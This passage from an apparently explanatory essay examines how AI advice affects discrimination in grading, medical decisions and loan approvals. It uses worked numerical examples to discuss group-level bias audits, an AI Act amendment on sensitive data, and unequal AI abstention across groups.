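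It is unclear why the label mattered. Goulas et al. attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as more competent than a harsh colleague, but they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's.

Monash Business School reports that future projects will examine whether AI reduces or amplifies the biases that teachers themselves bring to grading.

### Equal gains for two patients

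In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient describing symptoms of a possible heart problem. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with both actors reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment, then consulted GPT-4, after which they could change their answers.

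| Correct answers | White man | Black woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| After advice | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

Goh and colleagues conclude that the AI improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias. But decisions improved equally for both patients, so the original difference between them hardly changed. Whether the improvements were equal also depends on the measure, since wrong answers fell by about a third for the man and by nearly half for the woman.

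The physicians did better with the Black woman, whereas an earlier study with the same videos had found the opposite. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call. The trial had one case and 25 physicians for each patient, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in how much the advice helped.

GPT-4's advice did not vary with the patient's race or gender when the researchers checked it. The trial therefore tested whether physicians accept the same advice equally for both patients. It did not test whether they would notice if the AI recommended less care for one of them.

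### How a skewed AI can change people's own judgement

The experiment by von Felten and colleagues suggests that people can pick up an AI's bias even while rejecting most of its advice. Lay people diagnosed cases as a cold, influenza or dengue fever with advice from AI models. Both models were wrong on half of the cases shown, but one suggested dengue far too often. When participants' first answer was wrong and this model's advice was right, they switched to it only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model. They may have noticed that the model suggested dengue too often and stopped trusting it, even when it was correct.

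Even so, advice from the skewed model raised their odds of choosing dengue over a cold by more than half, while advice from the balanced model lowered those odds by about a fifth. Over the 60 cases with the skewed model, participants also chose dengue more often in the answers they gave before seeing its advice.

This study is only an analogy for discrimination, because its categories were diseases rather than groups of people. But a loan officer might similarly learn to expect trouble from groups of applicants that an AI often marks down. Requiring the officer to decide before seeing the AI's score would then not guarantee an independent judgement, because the officer would already have absorbed the AI's bias from earlier cases.

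### Why an alert about one case can miss discrimination

Suppose a bank's rules allow loan officers to approve or refuse any applicant with a borderline credit score. In one year, 100 borderline applicants come from group A and 100 from group B, and the two groups have the same mix of incomes, debts and payment histories:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 60 | 45 |
| Refused | 40 | 55 |

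Every refusal follows the rules and has a sensible reason on file, such as a short employment history, so a reviewer who reads the files one at a time will find nothing wrong. But if the officers had approved group B at the same rate as group A, 15 more people would have received loans. An alert on every refusal in group B would be right about those 15 and wrong about the other 40, and nobody could tell which were which.

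Software can sometimes detect discrimination in a single case by changing the applicant's gender and running the AI again. If the recommendation changes, the AI has used gender. This test can miss an AI that infers gender from other details, and nobody can rerun an officer's judgement this way. Detecting discrimination may not be enough to correct it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screens showed how gender affected each grade, but professionals still followed the generic AI as often as the fair one.

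### Alerts and audits by group

The bank could instead compare approval rates across many decisions. Suppose software alerts a manager whenever group B's approval rate is at least 10 percentage points below group A's. If officers approve 52.5% of both groups in the long run, any such alert is a false alarm. If they approve 60% of group A and 45% of group B, the alert should go off:

| Applicants in each group | Chance of a false alarm if the groups are treated alike | Chance of an alert if the real gap is 15 points |
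|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 68% |
| 100 | 9% | 78% |
| 400 | 0.3% | 93% |

With 20 applicants from each group, perhaps one officer's work over a few months, the alert is too unreliable to justify accusing anyone. It is much more useful with 400 per group, but a sample that large covers the whole bank or a large branch, so someone still has to find the cause. The alert takes longest to become useful for small groups. If group B makes up 5% of borderline applicants, the bank needs about 8,000 borderline applications to collect 400 from that group.

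A difference in approval rates does not prove discrimination unless the applicants are otherwise similar. If group B had larger debts, for example, officers might approve fewer of its members while treating everyone alike. An audit can adjust for such differences, as Gaudeul and colleagues did when they estimated the effect of gender. But adjustment can hide discrimination. If group B has larger debts because the bank has long charged its members higher interest, adjusting for debt treats the result of past discrimination as a legitimate reason for refusal.

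The bank also needs to know who belongs to each group, which can involve sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows organisations that use high-risk AI to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. The bank must first show that other data, including anonymised data, would not work, and it must protect the sensitive data and later delete them. The amendment does not oblige the bank to look for bias.

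In their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions for emerging bias and giving decision-makers data on their own biases. They base these recommendations on their findings and on workshops with experts and policymakers. They did not test either measure, and neither did the other experiments in this section.

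The effect of such alerts on people is hard to predict. An officer who learns of a 15-point gap might examine group B's files more carefully, approve a few weak applications to improve the figures, or dismiss the gap as chance. A bank could measure the effect by giving the alerts to a random half of its branches, then comparing the approval gap and the share of loans repaid between the two halves.

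### Limits on what the AI may use or decide

The Joint Research Centre has tested one relevant operating limit on people. The fair AI in its experiment was a generic AI with a limit on its inputs. This limit removed the gender bias in professionals' choices without anyone having to notice the bias, but it did not remove the nationality bias.

A bank could go further and keep the AI out of borderline decisions. The professionals who worked without AI favoured women and Germans, which suggests that taking away the generic AI would have replaced discrimination against women with discrimination against men. Such a limit is worthwhile if people discriminate less than the AI does, which the bank would have to measure by group before imposing it.

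When an AI identifies someone from a distance, for example by their face, Article 14 also requires two qualified people to separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, border control, migration and asylum if the requirement would be disproportionate. The two people may still confirm the same false match if they both find it harder to tell apart faces from one ethnic group.

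### When the AI abstains more often for one group

An AI that withholds advice when it is uncertain may do so more often for a group with few records in its training data. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for loans. The AI abstains on 100 applicants from group A and on 300 from group B, many of whom have short credit histories. It assesses the rest with 95% accuracy in both groups, so an audit of those assessments alone would show no inequality. It would have been right on 70% of the cases it passes to loan officers.

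The result depends on how well the officers decide those cases:

| | Correct for group A | Correct for group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 92.5% | 87.5% | 5 points |
| Officers are right on 80% of deferred cases | 93.5% | 90.5% | 3 points |
| Officers are right on 60% of deferred cases | 91.5% | 84.5% | 7 points |
| Officers are right on 80% for group A and 60% for group B | 93.5% | 84.5% | 9 points |

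Unequal abstention can therefore narrow the gap between groups if officers are more accurate than the AI on the deferred cases. If they are less accurate, it widens the gap, because group B has three times as many of these cases. The last row is the most worrying because deferral helps group A but harms group B. Officers are less accurate about group B, even though more of its cases are deferred to them.

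Requiring the AI to abstain equally often for both groups is a poor remedy. If it abstained on 200 applicants from each group and officers were right on 80% of them, the accuracy gap would shrink by half a point, but accuracy would fall for both groups, to 92% for group A and 89.5% for group B. The AI would abstain on some group A applicants it could have assessed well, and would assess some group B applicants for whom its predictions were uncertain.

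Abstention also has drawbacks that accuracy does not measure. If an officer's decision takes five days and the AI's is immediate, the average wait is half a day for group A and a day and a half for group B. Abstention can also change how people respond to later advice, and clinicians who saw a deferral message missed more of the treatments patients needed. Any such effects would be greater for the group for which the AI abstains more often.

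The bank should therefore record the abstention rate, the waiting time and the accuracy of the final decisions separately for each group. Accuracy is the hardest to measure, because the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of the borderline applicants it would otherwise refuse and see how many repay. This would cost some money in bad loans but produce the records that the AI lacks for group B.
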